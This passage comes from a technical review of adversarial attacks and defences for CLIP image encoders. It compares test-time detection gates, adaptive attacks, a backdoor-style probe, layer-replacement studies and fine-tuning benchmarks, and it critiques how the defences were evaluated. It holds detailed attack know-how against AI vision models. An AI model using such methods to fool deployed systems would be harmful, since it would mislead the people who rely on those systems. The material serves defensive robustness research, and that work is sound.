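for clean and attacked images. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. Under strong noise the order reverses, and attacked images drift much further. Malik, Naseer and Khan explain this by supposing that an attack places the embedding in a small, fragile region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise breaks the attack and lets the embedding return towards its original position.

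An earlier defence, the test-time counterattack (TTC) from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, uses weak noise to identify suspicious images, then changes their pixels to move their embeddings away from their original positions. *Beyond False Stability* keeps the counterattack but replaces the weak-noise test with a strong-noise gate, which flags an image if noise of 24/255 moves its embedding by more than 0.85. The results are for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, averaged over eight datasets. This model has 76.1% clean accuracy without a defence, and almost zero accuracy under attack.

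| Images that TTC alters | Clean | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Those flagged by weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Those flagged by strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

All three rows use the same correction, and accuracy under attack hardly changes. Clean accuracy varies by more than 50 points, depending only on which images TTC alters. The strong-noise gate leaves 90.34% of clean images unaltered and wrongly flags the other 9.7%. Clean accuracy falls by 2.9 points, so roughly three in ten of the wrongly flagged images go from correctly to incorrectly classified.

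The gate can't protect clean accuracy when added to a robustly trained encoder. In FARE and Delta-CLIP, clean and attacked images drift by similar amounts, presumably because adversarial training has removed the fragile regions.

### A correction that varies with the image

Weak attacks are the hardest to detect because their drift resembles that of clean images. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, use two kinds of evidence. They measure the drift under weaker and stronger noise, $D_{low}$ and $D_{high}$, and compute the relative increase

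$$R(x)=\frac{D_{high}(x)-D_{low}(x)}{D_{low}(x)}$$

ReACT-CLIP then alters the image mildly, for example by shifting and blurring it, and measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change. This second score, $J(x)$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method corrects the image only if $R+J$ is at least 0.7.

$R$ also sets the strength of the correction. ReACT-CLIP averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding through that average to a point equally far on the other side. The standard deviation of the noise is $0.03+0.042\,R(x)$, so a more suspicious image gets a stronger correction. For example, hypothetical drifts of 0.30 and 0.45 give an $R$ of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.051, while drifts of 0.20 and 0.50 give an $R$ of 1.5 and a noise level of 0.093.

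The next table compares the two gates with ViT-B/32 on 12 datasets, where undefended CLIP has 66.52% clean accuracy. The detection rates cover only images that CLIP originally classifies correctly.

| Gate | Clean images left alone | Attacks detected, 1/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ alone | 74.22% | 85.15% | 62.52% | 53.82% | 61.76% |
| $R+J$ | 95.44% | 93.24% | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% |

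With $R$ alone, the gate raises a false alarm for about a quarter of these clean images, and clean accuracy falls by 4.0 points. Adding $J$ cuts the false alarm rate to below 5% and the accuracy loss to 1.1 points. The gate also detects more of the weak attacks, so a change of threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The choice of threshold is still a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces clean accuracy from 66.15% to 64.54% and raises accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 55.27% to 59.62%. At 4/255, the same change adds only 0.7 points, because the gate detects almost every attack of that size at any of these thresholds.

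ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under attack stays close to 60% as the perturbation budget grows from 1/255 to 16/255. *ReACT-CLIP* presents this as an advantage over earlier corrections, which are tuned to one budget. As with ATAC, the steady accuracy also shows that the attack doesn't search for the worst case. The defence misses 6.8% of the attacks at 1/255, and an attacker with a larger budget could reuse those.

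The evaluation may also inflate robust accuracy slightly. The attack alters only images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. The others reach the defence unaltered, and any that it happens to correct count towards robust accuracy even though they were never attacked.

### Attackers who don't know about the defence

The experiments with drift gating and ReACT-CLIP create adversarial images by attacking undefended CLIP, then apply the defence to those images. *Beyond False Stability* acknowledges this and calls the setting realistic because attackers rely on publicly available models and don't know what defence a user has added. It adds that its baseline defences used the same protocol. *ReACT-CLIP* also argues that the setting is realistic, since attackers have the open-source model but don't know what runs on the user's side.

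Such attackers exist. For example, someone might alter an image to fool the public CLIP model and post it online, where many systems with different defences later process it. Accuracy on attacks against undefended CLIP is a reasonable measure for that situation.

It is much weaker evidence that a defence makes CLIP robust. A widely used defence won't stay secret, and the code for ReACT-CLIP is already public. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much knowing the defence helps attackers, using web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. With attackers who didn't know the defence, adding random noise gave 39.6% accuracy and JPEG compression 40.0%. When attackers took the defence into account, these fell to 12.1% and 8.3%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than its margins of error. *Keep It Real* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the record of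 earlier defences.

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still choose a different objective, and this choice can greatly change the result. ATAC falls from 81.4% to 35.4% under a targeted attack. Running AutoAttack on undefended CLIP reveals little about the effect of targeted attacks. In its standard form, AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images that withstood the previous ones. The first, an untargeted attack on the correct label, already fools CLIP on nearly all images, so the targeted attacks contribute very little.

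The protocol also makes comparisons with fine-tuned models misleading. Attacks on TeCoA or FARE normally use the gradients of the defended encoder, so the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In the ReACT-CLIP experiments, TeCoA scores 4.73% at 4/255 and ReACT-CLIP scores 61.04%. TeCoA's low score suggests that the attack targeted TeCoA's own encoder, while the attack on ReACT-CLIP targeted a model without the defence.

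### Results under adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack, which targets the whole defended system, gives a fairer test. Su and Balogh built two against ATAC. One allows the correction and maximises the loss of the corrected embedding. The other is designed to keep the drifts inconsistent so that ATAC never intervenes. At 4/255, they lowered average accuracy on six datasets from 79.7% to 7.7% and 24.6% respectively. (These averages are calculated from the individual results; the paper prints 76.67%, 7.21% and 24.25%.) Their adaptive attacks on TTC left it with even lower accuracy.

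*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports an adaptive test. Its method makes one small edit to CLIP's image encoder. The method looks for a direction in the encoder's activations that attacked images use but clean images hardly do. The edit connects this direction to a signal that the defender can read, much as a malicious backdoor connects a hidden trigger to a chosen output. When the signal exceeds a threshold, the method adjusts the image's pixels to move its internal representation back towards those of clean images. Clean images mostly skip this step and take 3.75 milliseconds, compared with 3.37 for the original CLIP, while attacked images take about 57.

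On 16 datasets with ViT-B/16, the method lowers clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1% and raises accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3%. The adaptive test covers only ImageNet, where clean accuracy falls from 63.9% to 60.3%. The following table compares the adaptive results with the original ones, using the more damaging attack where there are two.

| Defence | Test data | Budget | Original test | Adaptive attack |
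|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| ATAC | six datasets | 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| TTC | the same six | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| Backdoor as Probe | ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |

The defences can't be ranked because their perturbation budgets differ too much. Backdoor as Probe keeps the most accuracy, but it was also tested against the smallest perturbations and probably the weakest adaptive attack. That attack lowers the detection signal while raising the edited model's loss on the attacked image, but it doesn't differentiate through the pixel adjustment that follows detection, the same omission that made CLIPure look robust.

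ATAC's 7.7% is also an upper bound, because both of its adaptive attacks ran for only ten steps and an attacker could choose whichever works better on each image. Drift gating and ReACT-CLIP have no comparable results. An adaptive test of either would have to average over the random noise and target the gate and the correction together, since an attack succeeds if it gets past the gate or if the image is still misclassified after correction.

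## Why robustness costs accuracy, and where in the network the cost arises

Every fine-tuned encoder in the earlier sections is, on average, less accurate than CLIP on clean images from unseen datasets. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether such a loss is unavoidable or caused by the training methods. Most of that debate concerns classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so it applies only partly to CLIP. More recently, researchers have studied which layers of fine-tuned encoders make them robust and which lower their accuracy.

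### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features each contain a faint trace of it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

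With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then almost always wrong. The attack is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

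Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. The strong feature is wrong in five of every 100 clean examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most one error in 100, so it must get at least four of those five right by following the weak features instead. The attack creates the same disagreement in the other 95 examples, except that now the weak features are the wrong ones. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, which is 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

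$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%, and at 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can also be 95%. More training data can't raise the limit, because it follows from the data distribution.

The result assumes that the attack budget is at least twice the weak features' signal and that the strong feature is imperfect. These assumptions may not hold for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues therefore also make the weaker argument that current models may rely on fragile features even where better ones exist, and lose accuracy when training removes the fragile ones.

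The argument also applies to zero-shot use, but which features matter depends on the class list. Fine texture may help little in telling dogs from trucks but be essential for distinguishing aircraft models or types of farmland. CLIP's training ends before anyone chooses the classes, so removing a fragile feature can leave accuracy on ImageNet unchanged while greatly reducing it on other datasets.

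### Splitting the robust error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{robust}=R_{natural}+R_{boundary}$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to alter the prediction. Applied to the results from FARE's original experiments, with ViT-L/14 on 13 unseen datasets and attacks at 4/255, the split looks like this:

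| Encoder | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 26.9% | 73.1% | 100.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 45.8% | 22.3% | 68.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 38.9% | 28.7% | 67.6% |

TeCoA and FARE have almost the same robust error, but TeCoA misclassifies more images before any attack and has fewer correctly classified images near a decision boundary.

TRADES, the training method in the same paper, has one loss term for each part. The first is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The second, which has an adjustable weight, penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy. PMG-AFT compares clean and attacked probabilities in a similar way.

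A perfect classifier would have zero error of both kinds, so the split doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. It is only a way of counting errors, and it works for any class list, including one chosen after training. The TRADES loss is more limited because it compares probabilities over the training classes. Another weakness, identified in *THAT* (2021), is that when there are many classes, those with near-zero probability account for most of the loss's second term. *THAT* compares feature vectors instead, which suits zero-shot use better.

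### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on real images. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212, or about 54/255, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. For a subset of ImageNet classes, with a few duplicate or very noisy images removed, the smallest distance is 0.180 and the attack limit is 0.005.

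If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a simple rule is accurate and withstands any attack smaller than $r$. Write $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ for the set of all possible images of class $i$. The rule picks the class with the nearest member:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_i\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

An attacked image is less than $r$ from its original, so it must be more than $r$ from every image of any other class. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 27/255.

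Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. The robust methods they tested, including TRADES, did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for two of them and improved clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

However, they acknowledge that their measurements cover only finite datasets. In the constructed task with 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack can change each feature by only 0.06. A dataset sampled from that task would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for the task can be both highly accurate and robust. Large distances between the photographs in a dataset therefore don't show that a classifier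 can be both.

Even when the classes are truly separated, a training method may fail to produce a robust classifier simply because the data don't contain enough information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of two-class tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, barely better than guessing.

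The separation argument is weaker still for zero-shot use, because the simple rule needs every possible image of each class and CLIP gets only the class name. Separation also depends on the class list, and someone can always choose classes that divide nearly identical images. There is better evidence that training matters. Delta-CLIP, which Wang and colleagues trained on attacked images from the start, outperforms FARE, though its scale also contributes.

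### Replacing CLIP's layers with FARE's

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible. The patch-embedding layer of CLIP's image transformer converts each patch of pixels into a vector, and a stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block begins with an attention module, which combines information from different patches, and adds the module's output to the block's input.

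The team replaced parts of the original CLIP, from the input onwards, with those of an encoder that they had fine-tuned with FARE on ImageNet at 4/255. After each replacement they measured accuracy on Caltech256 under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing only the patch-embedding layer raised accuracy from 0 to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. The pattern was similar with parts from TeCoA and on four other datasets of everyday objects.

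A separate comparison of the layers' outputs also suggests that the loss of accuracy arises at the start of the network. The first block of the fine-tuned encoders does not resemble any layer of the original CLIP. CLIP's first block most resembles their third to sixth blocks, so the fine-tuned encoders seem to process edges and textures later than CLIP does.

### Low-pass filtering and constant attention

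The patch-embedding layer applies learned filters to each patch. Nie and colleagues used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly these filters respond to gradual changes across a patch (low frequencies) and to abrupt changes from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). FARE's filters respond more strongly than CLIP's to low frequencies and less strongly to high ones, which makes the layer a low-pass filter. If an attack raises one pixel by 4/255 and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, averaging the two, as a low-pass filter does, cancels the attack but preserves larger shapes, such as the outline of a cat.

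This should help against ordinary attacks, which rely heavily on fine detail. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on a test-time defence, found that about 89% of the attack gradient's energy for ViT-L/14 was in the middle and high frequencies.

The first attention module changes in a different way. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95 for FARE and 0.37 for CLIP. For pairs of different photographs, it was 0.985 for FARE and again 0.37 for CLIP. FARE's module therefore adds nearly the same values whatever the picture shows, and an attack can hardly change them. Information about the picture still reaches the next layers because the block keeps its input and adds the module's output to it.

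Nie and colleagues found that FARE's module directs much of its attention to white or blank regions, and they suggest that these regions absorb small perturbations. That suggestion is doubtful, because an attacker can darken a white pixel by the full budget. The patch-embedding layer is linear, so this changes the patch's vector as much as an equal change to any other pixel would.

### The damage in the deeper layers

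On ImageNet, replacing the early layers raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On flowers, food and cars, which FARE did not train on, replacing the middle and deep layers as well gradually lowers both. Nie and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting. The deeper layers combine simple features into meaningful ones, and fine-tuning adjusts these combinations to ImageNet's objects. FARE's loss constrains the network only on its training images, so the deeper layers can change how they handle features that matter for orchids but rarely appear in ImageNet.

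Accuracy therefore seems to fall for two reasons. The filtering out of detail in the early layers resembles the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe, in which robustness requires giving up useful but fragile features. The damage in the deeper layers fits Yang and colleagues' view that training methods generalise poorly, and a better method might avoid this damage. The evidence on clean accuracy doesn't depend on how the team ran its attacks.

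### R-Adapt: a filter and a fixed attention output

R-Adapt (adversarial robustness adaptation) imitates the two early changes and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It adds two parts.

1. **An input filter.** A Gaussian filter multiplies each frequency in the image by $e^{-D^2/(2D_0^2)}$, where $D$ is the distance from zero frequency and $D_0$ is normally 40. This keeps 88% of the signal at $D=20$, 61% at 40 and 14% at 80.
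2. **A fixed anchor.** The output $\mathbf{h}$ of the first attention module becomes $\alpha\mathbf{A}+\beta\mathbf{h}$, where the anchor $\mathbf{A}$ is the same for every image.

The anchor can be the module's output for a white image, taken from either CLIP or a fine-tuned encoder such as FARE. With an anchor from FARE, $\alpha$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0, so a constant replaces the module's output entirely. In a third version, R-Adapt+, only the anchor is trained, on attacked copies of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with $\alpha$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.2.

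The table shows the reported averages over 16 datasets, including ImageNet. The encoder is probably ViT-L/14, because the baseline accuracies closely match those for ViT-L/14 in the team's earlier paper.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

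R-Adapt+ leads FARE by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 under attack, despite training on about 640 times fewer images. The lead is very large on clean satellite images, where R-Adapt+ has 45.6% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for FARE in the earlier paper and 54.8% for CLIP. Changes to the deeper layers may therefore cause much of the loss on satellite images seen in so many of the fine-tuning experiments.

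### Whether the attack passed through the filter

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* doesn't specify whether the attacks on R-Adapt used gradients through the filter and the anchor. Outsiders could not check, because in March 2026 the *R-Adapt* page still listed the code as "coming soon". The numbers are strong evidence that the team attacked undefended CLIP and tested every defence on the resulting images.

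The clearest sign is that the fine-tuned baselines lose so little accuracy. The next table compares their results with those from FARE's original experiments, in which the attack targeted each defended encoder directly. The dataset lists differ, but both use a training budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Original, clean | Original, 4/255 | R-Adapt paper, clean | R-Adapt paper, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
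| TeCoA | 54.2% | 31.9% | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 32.4% | 56.2% | 52.8% |

A direct attack lowers FARE's accuracy by 28.7 points, but FARE's accuracy falls by only 3.4 points in the R-Adapt tests. The attack budget also has little effect on accuracy in those tests. Under C&W, another gradient-based attack, TeCoA scores 48.7% at 1/255, 48.8% at 2/255 and 48.7% at 4/255.

Some experiments report higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, TeCoA's accuracy on aircraft is 10.6% on clean images and 15.1% on attacked ones, which would make no sense if the attack had targeted TeCoA. In the R-Adapt experiments, a longer-trained version of R-Adapt+ reaches 89.5% on attacked Caltech256 images, while undefended CLIP reaches 88.1% on clean ones. ATAC produced the same pattern because the attack leaked the correct label.

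The tests on LLaVA deliberately use an attack that ignores the defence. The attack creates its adversarial images with the undefended version of LLaVA's image encoder, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. R-Adapt+ raises the share of captions that name the right object from 21.3% to 85.3%, but only against this kind of attack.

An attacker who knows about the filter could use lower-frequency patterns. A wave with an amplitude of 4/255 at $D=40$ still has an amplitude of about 2.4/255 after filtering, and ordinary attacks at 1/255 reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. Whatever passes the filter then bypasses the fixed anchor and enters later blocks that are identical to those of undefended CLIP. Training doesn't prepare R-Adapt+ for such an attack, because its loss uses a ready-made set of attacked images and has no inner maximisation.

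Some of the robustness could still be real. In the team's earlier paper, attacks limited to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. Measuring how much is real requires an attack on the complete system, with gradients through both added parts. Until someone runs that attack, the 4.4-point gain in robustness is unreliable, and the comparison of clean accuracy may be between a robust encoder and one that is not robust at all.

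### Early layers and the final embedding

The same doubt applies to the layer replacements. On Caltech256, R-Adapt's Gaussian filter alone gives 57.5% accuracy under attack, close to the 55.0% from FARE's patch-embedding layer. If the attacks were made for undefended CLIP, both numbers mainly measure how well blurring removes an existing perturbation. CLIP with two FARE parts scores 80.7%, which also looks too high, since the complete FARE encoder scored 64.1% under a direct attack at the same budget on the closely related Caltech-101.

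Where the cost arises matters for defences such as LAAT and TIMA, which rearrange the class text embeddings. A defence can also reduce how far an attack shifts the image embedding, regardless of where the text embeddings lie. R-Adapt tries to do this in the network's early layers. If it withstood a direct attack, robustness would not require rearranging the classes or changing the deeper layers.

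FARE is good evidence that robustness doesn't require rearranging the embeddings. Its training targets are CLIP's own embeddings, and it is as robust as TeCoA on unseen datasets under direct attacks at 4/255. But FARE changes every layer, so it doesn't show whether the deeper layers have to change.

The obvious first test would be to attack each partly replaced encoder directly. The layers should also be replaced from the output backwards, because starting at the input attributes to the early layers any robustness that the later ones could also have supplied. A further test would be to train only the patch-embedding layer and the first block with FARE's loss, generating new attacks at every step. If that encoder were as robust as FARE under a direct attack and more accurate on unseen datasets, FARE's changes to the deeper layers would be reducing accuracy unnecessarily.

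## The defences compared under matched conditions

A defence can beat FARE in one paper and do worse than it in another because the datasets, attacks and baselines differ. Comparisons are safest when one team puts several defences through the same test. Cui et al., Xing et al. and Waseda et al. each did this for TeCoA, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and FARE. However, the three teams trained the older methods differently, which can matter as much as the choice of method.

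### Seven methods at four budgets

Cui and colleagues made the widest comparison. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested each model at the attack budget used in its training, running 20 rounds of each of AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks. The comparison includes AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. AGFT trains the encoder so that an attacked image gets a softened version of the class probabilities that the original CLIP gives the clean image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, both averaged over ImageNet and 15 unseen datasets.

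| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31 / 38.43 | 49.20 / 26.33 | 42.87 / 18.87 | 37.45 / 13.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58 / 42.72 | 54.08 / 31.99 | 46.29 / 22.63 | 42.01 / 17.59 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.37 / 37.66 | 52.57 / 29.32 | 47.72 / 23.16 | 43.86 / 18.71 |
| FARE | 61.90 / 38.66 | 57.09 / 29.34 | 52.46 / 22.80 | 47.74 / 17.88 |
| QT-AFT | 61.03 / 39.55 | 56.07 / 29.86 | 52.06 / 23.40 | 48.00 / 18.66 |
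| AGFT | 60.94 / 43.18 | 56.35 / 33.60 | 52.54 / 26.55 | 48.97 / 21.41 |
| TRAG | 63.66 / 44.39 | 59.60 / 35.09 | 56.35 / 28.12 | 54.55 / 22.18 |

Undefended CLIP has 65.60% clean accuracy on these datasets. FARE loses 3.7 points at 1/255, and TeCoA loses 9.3. Each additional 1/255 lowers FARE's clean accuracy by nearly five points and TeCoA's by five to seven.

TRAG comes first in every column, but the team developed both TRAG and AGFT, which usually comes second in robustness. The averages include ImageNet, where TRAG gains accuracy and FARE loses it. On the 15 unseen datasets alone, TRAG's lead over FARE in clean accuracy at 2/255 falls from 2.5 points to 1.7. The team chose the weight of TRAG's penalty using the same datasets on which it reports results, but TRAG beat all the other methods on both averages at every weight tried, from 5 to 25. Random variation between training runs has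 little effect on the ranking, since the standard deviation of the average over five runs was at most 0.2 points for any method.

The perturbation budgets stop at 4/255. *TIMA*'s comparison reaches 8/255, but its attack was too weak to give reliable results, and the LORE experiments at 10/255 compare LORE only with FARE.

### Methods that lose on both accuracies

At 2/255, TRAG has the highest clean and robust accuracy, and TeCoA has the lowest of both. PMG-AFT reaches about 54% clean and 32% robust accuracy, while FARE has higher clean accuracy (57%) but lower robust accuracy (29%). QT-AFT's results are close to FARE's.

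TeCoA has lower clean and robust accuracy than PMG-AFT, FARE and QT-AFT at all four budgets. At each budget, at least one other method also outperforms TGA-ZSR on both measures. At 1/255 and 2/255, PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE but less accurate on clean images, so a user could reasonably prefer either. At 3/255 and 4/255, FARE is better on both.

Xing et al. and Waseda et al. also found that another method beat TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy. Xing et al. tested with perturbations of 1/255 and found that the full version of AdvFLYP beat TeCoA and PMG-AFT on both measures, though FARE had the highest clean accuracy. Waseda et al. tested at 4/255 and found that QT-AFT beat all the other methods on both.

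### Where the comparisons disagree

Thirteen unseen datasets appear in both Cui's and Xing's comparisons. Both teams trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255, so their averages over these datasets should be close.

| Method | Clean, Xing and colleagues | Robust, Xing and colleagues | Clean, Cui and colleagues | Robust, Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 54.7% | 34.4% | 57.4% | 39.8% |
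| PMG-AFT | 57.7% | 36.3% | 60.5% | 43.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.6% | 0.1% | 57.9% | 37.5% |
| FARE | 63.1% | 22.5% | 63.7% | 40.5% |

The teams' clean accuracies differ by less than three points. Even those for undefended CLIP differ by two points, probably because the teams worded their prompts differently. The robust accuracies of TeCoA and PMG-AFT differ by five to eight points. Xing's team ran the full AutoAttack, which is stronger than 20 rounds of two of its component attacks.

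The attack can't explain FARE's gap of 18 points. FARE is 12 points less robust than TeCoA in Xing's tests but slightly more robust in Cui's. Xing's FARE model is probably the unusual one. It kept 3.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255 on Xing's 14 datasets, whereas the FARE model in the LORE experiments, with the same encoder and training budget, kept 17.0% on a similar list of datasets.

A possible cause is the attack used in training. FARE starts with two identical encoders, so the distance between their embeddings of an unaltered image is zero and has zero gradient. PGD then has no direction for its first step unless it starts from a random point. FARE's recipe uses ten PGD steps, but Xing and colleagues describe two for their training runs. If they also used two for FARE, it may have trained on very weak attacks.

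Results for TGA-ZSR vary even more, from 0.1% to 37.5%. Yu's team reported 30.77% under AutoAttack after changing a loss weight, and other teams may have used other weights. The cause of the variation is still unknown, so TGA-ZSR can't yet be ranked reliably.

QT-AFT's lead over FARE is also smaller outside its own paper. At 4/255, Waseda and colleagues, using ViT-B/16, measured a lead of 1.3 points on clean images and 3.4 under attack. Cui and colleagues, using ViT-B/32, measured leads of 0.3 and 0.8 points.

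### TeCoA with a better recipe

TeCoA's original recipe uses two PGD steps, ten passes through the data and the SGD optimiser. Schlarmann and colleagues changed this to ten steps, two passes and AdamW when they compared TeCoA with FARE. Both recipes run 20 PGD steps per image in total, so the change adds no attack computation. Waseda and colleagues adopted the new recipe and confirmed that it worked better. Cui and colleagues kept the original recipe for each baseline.

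Schlarmann's and Cui's teams both trained ViT-L/14 on ImageNet at 2/255, which makes it possible to see what the recipe does.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Cars, clean | Flowers, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, re-tuned | 80.2% | 62.3% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
| TeCoA, original recipe | 71.8% | 39.9% | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| FARE, Schlarmann's team | 74.2% | 46.1% | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| FARE, Cui's team | 72.5% | 46.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
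| TRAG | 83.1% | 62.7% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

The two FARE models score within three points of each other on every measure, so the tests are reasonably comparable. The two TeCoA models differ by 22 points in robust accuracy on ImageNet. TeCoA trains on the labels, yet with the original recipe it is less robust there than FARE. The new recipe makes it far more robust than FARE and almost as robust as TRAG. TRAG's lead of nearly 23 points over TeCoA in ImageNet robustness therefore comes almost entirely from comparing it with an undertrained TeCoA model.

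However, the re-tuned model's clean accuracy on the cars and flowers datasets is about five points lower. Better training made TeCoA fit ImageNet more closely, so TRAG's advantage of about 16 points on those two datasets becomes more convincing.

FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 also depends on TeCoA's recipe. With the original recipe, FARE leads by 10.3 points on clean images and 3.9 under attack. In the two comparisons with a re-tuned TeCoA, it leads by about seven points on clean images and only half a point under attack. These two comparisons use different encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but their results agree well.

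Waseda's results also show that a baseline can catch up with a newer method. The results are averages over 16 unseen datasets, with ViT-B/16 trained and attacked at 4/255. The last column leaves out the two-class PCAM dataset.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, re-tuned | 43.3% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1% | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.7% |
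| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% |

PMG-AFT adds two terms to TeCoA's loss, but it is no better than the re-tuned TeCoA when PCAM is excluded. Waseda and colleagues gave only TeCoA the improved recipe and ran PMG-AFT with its original settings, so the comparison may now favour TeCoA. FARE's small lead over TeCoA under attack depends on PCAM, where FARE again does no better than guessing.

### What else moves the figures

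Weak attacks favour whichever model has the higher clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues also tested an attack that limits the total change to an image (its L2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. If the attacker spread the allowed change evenly, each value would move by only a third of one intensity level. Under this attack, FARE led TeCoA by 4.1 points, close to its lead on clean images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it led by 0.6 points.

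Changing the type of attack can have a larger effect. When Xing and colleagues attacked their TeCoA model at 4/255, it kept 5.25% accuracy on satellite images under PGD and 0.08% under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues report that attacks are also considerably stronger when computed with 32-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, and they used 32 bits throughout.

A model's robustness falls quickly when an attack exceeds the perturbation budget used in training. In Xing's tests, TeCoA trained at 1/255 kept 2.49% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. TeCoA trained at 4/255 kept 13.95% in Cui's tests, though under a shorter attack. Comparing a method trained at 4/255 with a baseline trained at 1/255 is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

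Cui and colleagues repeated their comparison at 2/255 with three other encoders. The table gives average percent accuracy over the 16 datasets. TGA-ZSR has no result for the convolutional ResNet-101.

| Method | Clean, ViT-B/16 | Clean, ViT-L/14 | Clean, ResNet-101 | Robust, ViT-B/16 | Robust, ViT-L/14 | Robust, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.38 | 64.12 | 31.65 | 30.18 | 39.99 | 16.45 |
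| PMG-AFT | 55.58 | 63.85 | 47.01 | 31.21 | 43.40 | 27.69 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.23 | 60.82 | – | 33.02 | 40.34 | – |
| FARE | 60.28 | 69.06 | 51.87 | 32.69 | 45.03 | 20.26 |
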